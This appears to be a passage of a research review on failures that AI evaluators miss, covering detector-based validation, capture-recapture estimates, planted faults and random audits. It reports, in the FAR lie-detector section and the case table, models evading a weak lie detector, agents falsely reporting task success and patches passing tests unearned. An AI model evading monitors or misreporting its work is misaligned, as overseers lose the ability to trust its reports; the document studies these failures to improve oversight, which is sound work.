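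*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an example, summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, to show the difference between training models to pass a test and using the test only to reject models. Suppose 10 of every 100 training methods produce an aligned AI, here one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of the others, but a model can easily learn to get round it. If developers train models to pass the test, the misaligned ones learn to pass too, and only 10% of the models that pass are aligned. If they instead discard each model that fails and try another method, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, along with 9 of the 90 others, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

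Trying more methods does not raise the chance that a model that passes is aligned, just as more retries don't make accepted answers more reliable. Passing a weak test is also only slight evidence of alignment. In a harder case that MacDermott considers, 1% of models are aligned and the aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

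Some repairs remove visible and hidden failures together because both have the same cause. When Li and Guo added the accepted search terms to a service's description, models stopped sending terms that the service silently ignored, whether or not a user would have noticed the failure. General improvements to models can have the same effect. Newer models failed far less often on the old ChatGPT prompts that Potts and Sudhof reused, even though users had not complained about most of the original failures. However, the AI judge may have missed some of the newer models' errors.

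Even training on approval can reduce hidden failures if the evaluator is good enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment by the research organisation FAR. Raters in the experiment preferred lies they did not detect, and a lie detector helped with the ratings. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Limiting how far training could change the model also helped.

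### What exposed the failures in earlier cases

The cases described so far offer a partial test of Wentworth's argument and the replies.

| Case | Evaluator | What it saw | What exposed the failure | How long that took | Rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler (Zhao and colleagues) | Visible tests | Output on known programs | Held-out tests | Immediate, by design | Gap between two test scores |
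| Copied fixes (Luo and colleagues) | Projects' own tests | Behaviour of the patch | AI judges that read the runs | Not reported | Unearned share of passes |
| Patches unfit to merge (METR) | Projects' own tests | Behaviour of the patch | Review by maintainers | Not reported | Share of passing patches rejected |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Users in an A/B test | Replies they liked | Users' comments and staff monitoring | About three days after release began | None |
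| Persuasive wrong answers (Wen and colleagues) | Judges with little time | An argument and a long passage | Answer key | Immediate, by design | Miss rate |
| Unreported chatbot failures (Potts and Sudhof) | Users | The reply | AI labelling of old conversations | About two to three years | Share of failures without a complaint |
| Personal assistant (Wu) | Automatic checks | Normal status indicators | Mostly a person reading the output | 13 hours to 60 days | Share of known incidents found by a person |
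| False claims of success (Advani) | Simulated customer | The agent's closing message | Independent record of the task | Immediate, by design | Share of failures reported as successes |
| Core 59 (Dixit and colleagues) | Logs and health monitoring | No errors | Missing files | Not reported | Share of devices with defects |
| Wrong penalty in TRL (Bajaj) | Training curves | Normal loss and reward | Comparison with a published formula | Not reported | None for this bug |

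In every case, somebody discovered the failure from information that the evaluator had not used. This supports Wentworth's claim that further repairs guided by the same evaluator would have missed the failure, but it also supports the reply that there are often other ways to find such failures. The table can't show how often, because it includes only failures that somebody has discovered.

Researchers who build an answer key into an experiment learn about a false pass at once. In systems already in use, discovery took between 13 hours and several years where the delay is known. Most failures found in ordinary use, though not the TRL bug, had a side effect that a person could notice, such as an odd tone, a shallow digest or a missing file.

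Finding one failure can help people find others. The short program that reproduced core 59's errors also exposed defects in more processors. The repair loop can therefore reach hidden failures of a known kind, but not failures of a kind that nobody has encountered.

There is less evidence that training on approval creates hidden failures. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after such training, but the reward model had not seen the passages. Accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues gave it the passages. These results and the lie-detector experiment suggest that Wentworth's fear is most justified where the evaluator cannot check what it approves.

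### Why the rates should not be combined

The rates in these studies measure different things, so their average, about 59%, does not describe any real group of failures and cannot serve as an estimate of how often failures pass evaluation. Potts and Sudhof's 78% is the share of failed conversations in which the user showed no sign of trouble. Advani's 45% is the share of failed airline tasks that ended with a claim of success. Bajaj's 53% is the share of incidents that set off no alert in a wider collection of 36 known incidents, separate from the TRL case.

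Ulurmak and Kurban (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but declined to calculate a combined figure, because the studies used different benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers, and a change in procedure can change what a study estimates. For example, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time in one attempt is much more effective than one that needs a hundred attempts to reach the same rate.

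Ulurmak and Kurban recorded an attack's success rate together with the target model, the judge and the number of attempts. If a study left out such details, they dropped the comparison and kept only a narrower claim. They asked whether several studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, and whether differences in procedure could explain the disagreements, rather than counting how many studies favoured each side.

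Combining rates can mislead even when they measure the same thing. Suppose a judge misses 10% of 900 easy failures and 60% of 100 hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 15%, but a developer whose system produces mostly hard failures should expect a rate close to 60%.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an agent's score for an AI judge's errors only if people have checked the judge on comparable runs, and otherwise reporting a range of possible scores. The researchers had not yet tried this method on real evaluations with live AI judges.

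### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A developer can sometimes estimate the number of undiscovered failures in one system by comparing two detectors, such as a test suite and a human reviewer. Suppose one detector finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The detector that found 40 caught 20 of the other's 30, which suggests that it catches two thirds of all failures. If 40 is two thirds of the total, the total is 60:

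estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The detectors found 50 different failures between them, so about 10 remain unseen.

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for proofreading in 1975. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out Pólya's reasoning. If a text contains e errors and two readers catch shares p and q of them, the readers find about pe and qe errors. If they work independently, they have about pqe errors in common, and

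(pe × qe) / pqe = e

Klazar also proved that the estimate's percentage error is very likely to be small if the text contains enough errors, the readers work independently, and any given reader is equally likely to catch each error. Real failures seldom meet these conditions, because some are much easier to find than others.

Suppose a system has 50 easy failures, of which each detector catches 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each catches 10%. Each detector finds 45 failures on average, and about 32.5 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of about 62 failures instead of 100. The detectors have found about 57 different failures, so the developer would expect about 5 more, but more than 40 remain. The easy failures make the two lists overlap heavily, which makes both detectors look better than they are.

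False passes that neither detector can recognise are the extreme case. If the system with an estimated 60 failures has another 40 of these, the detectors' lists don't change and the estimate stays at 60, but the true number of unseen failures is 50 instead of 10. The method misses the extra 40 because it only estimates how many failures the detectors missed by chance.

In 1992, researchers brought capture-recapture to software inspections, in which people read documents or code to find defects (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*). It could be useful there because inspections miss many defects. They catch 57% on average, according to a review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

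*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared capture-recapture estimates with the known numbers of defects in requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the methods that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5–16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining defects, and proposed a correction based on experience.

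An estimate that is too low can still help with a decision. In simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger, a version of the formula for small numbers was better at deciding when to repeat an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. This version, by the statistician Chapman, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors the two detectors found, and m is the number both found. The formula gives a result even when the lists have nothing in common, but that result may be worthless. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case in which one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12. The estimated total is 12, which implies that none remain, but a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence for that conclusion.

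Researchers have rarely used these methods on AI systems so far. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how many distinct units, such as useful changes to a prompt, its sampling has not yet found. If most samples repeat earlier finds, few units probably remain, while many units found only once suggest that more remain. The paper notes that this estimate also tends to be too low.

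*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compared two automatic methods of classifying 2,000 markets. One flagged 49 and the other 56, with 30 in common. This overlap gives an estimated total of about 91, which is 16 more than the 75 that the two methods found between them. The paper uses the estimate to diagnose the classifiers rather than as a true total, because the estimate is too low when classifiers tend to flag the same markets.

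AI judges are especially likely to have this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one automatic judge had confidently gotten wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Two such judges would catch mostly the same failures and miss many of the same ones. Developers would get a better estimate from detectors that work differently from each other, such as Meta's two screening methods. The formula suggests that those methods together missed only about 2% of defects, but this figure excludes defects that neither can detect.

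### Planting known faults

Developers can measure a detector more directly by planting faults and counting how many it catches. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 report by Mills at IBM. Suppose a developer plants 50 faults in a program, and testing finds 40 of them along with 20 real ones. If testing also catches 80% of the real faults, the program had 25 and 5 remain.

The method underestimates how many real faults remain if the planted faults are easier to find. For example, if the 20 real faults that testing caught were only 40% of the total, there were 50 and 30 remain. Briand and colleagues cite a 1987 book by Musa and colleagues, which argues that planted faults are much easier to find because real ones are hard to imitate.

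Later experiments support Musa's objection. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software many altered inputs. The fuzzers typically found planted bugs significantly sooner than natural ones. A tool that plants a bug needs an input that reaches it, so it tends to put bugs near code that is easy to reach. Placing bugs at random would not solve this, because some might then be impossible to trigger.

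*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar difference with AI reviewers. Twelve models reviewed computer chip code that contained either real bugs, written by language models, or planted ones. On the same designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A developer who relied on the planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of three. One likely reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, such as by turning a plus into a minus, while a language model's bug is part of code that looks right throughout.

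The planted bugs also showed nothing new about the reviewers' more common mistake, rejecting correct designs, which they did 21–22% of the time in both conditions. The real bugs had a different problem, which was that errors in the simulations used as an answer key distorted one result. Before the researchers audited those simulations, most models appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source.

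Planted faults, unlike capture-recapture, can reveal a kind of failure that all the detectors miss. If developers suspect that such a kind exists, they can plant examples and check whether any detector catches them. But they have to think of that kind of failure first, so a high catch rate is little evidence about failures that nobody has imagined.

### Checking a random sample of accepted outputs

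Developers can find failures they didn't anticipate by checking a random sample of accepted outputs more thoroughly. At the start of the repair example, 25 of every 900 accepted outputs were wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one wrong output. The developers could then add that kind of failure to their tests, and the repair loop could begin to work on it.

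Finding nothing is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers prompts on which a model fails only occasionally. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N attempts is

(1 − p)^N

A prompt that fails 1% of the time will produce 20 good answers in a row 82% of the time. Even 300 attempts would all succeed about 5% of the time. One paper proposes trying every prompt a few times to learn which are likely to fail, then testing those more heavily. This should find more failures with the same number of attempts, but the measured failure rate would overstate the average unless the developers correct for how they chose the prompts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing a random sample of runs, each with a known chance of being selected, which makes that correction possible.

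Auditing a random sample removes the bias towards failures that somebody happened to notice, but it doesn't make the other failures easier to recognise. A hurried person, or an AI judge that shares the original evaluator's blind spots, will pass many of the same errors. The audit therefore needs something the evaluator lacked, such as an independent record, a known answer or enough time to work through the problem.
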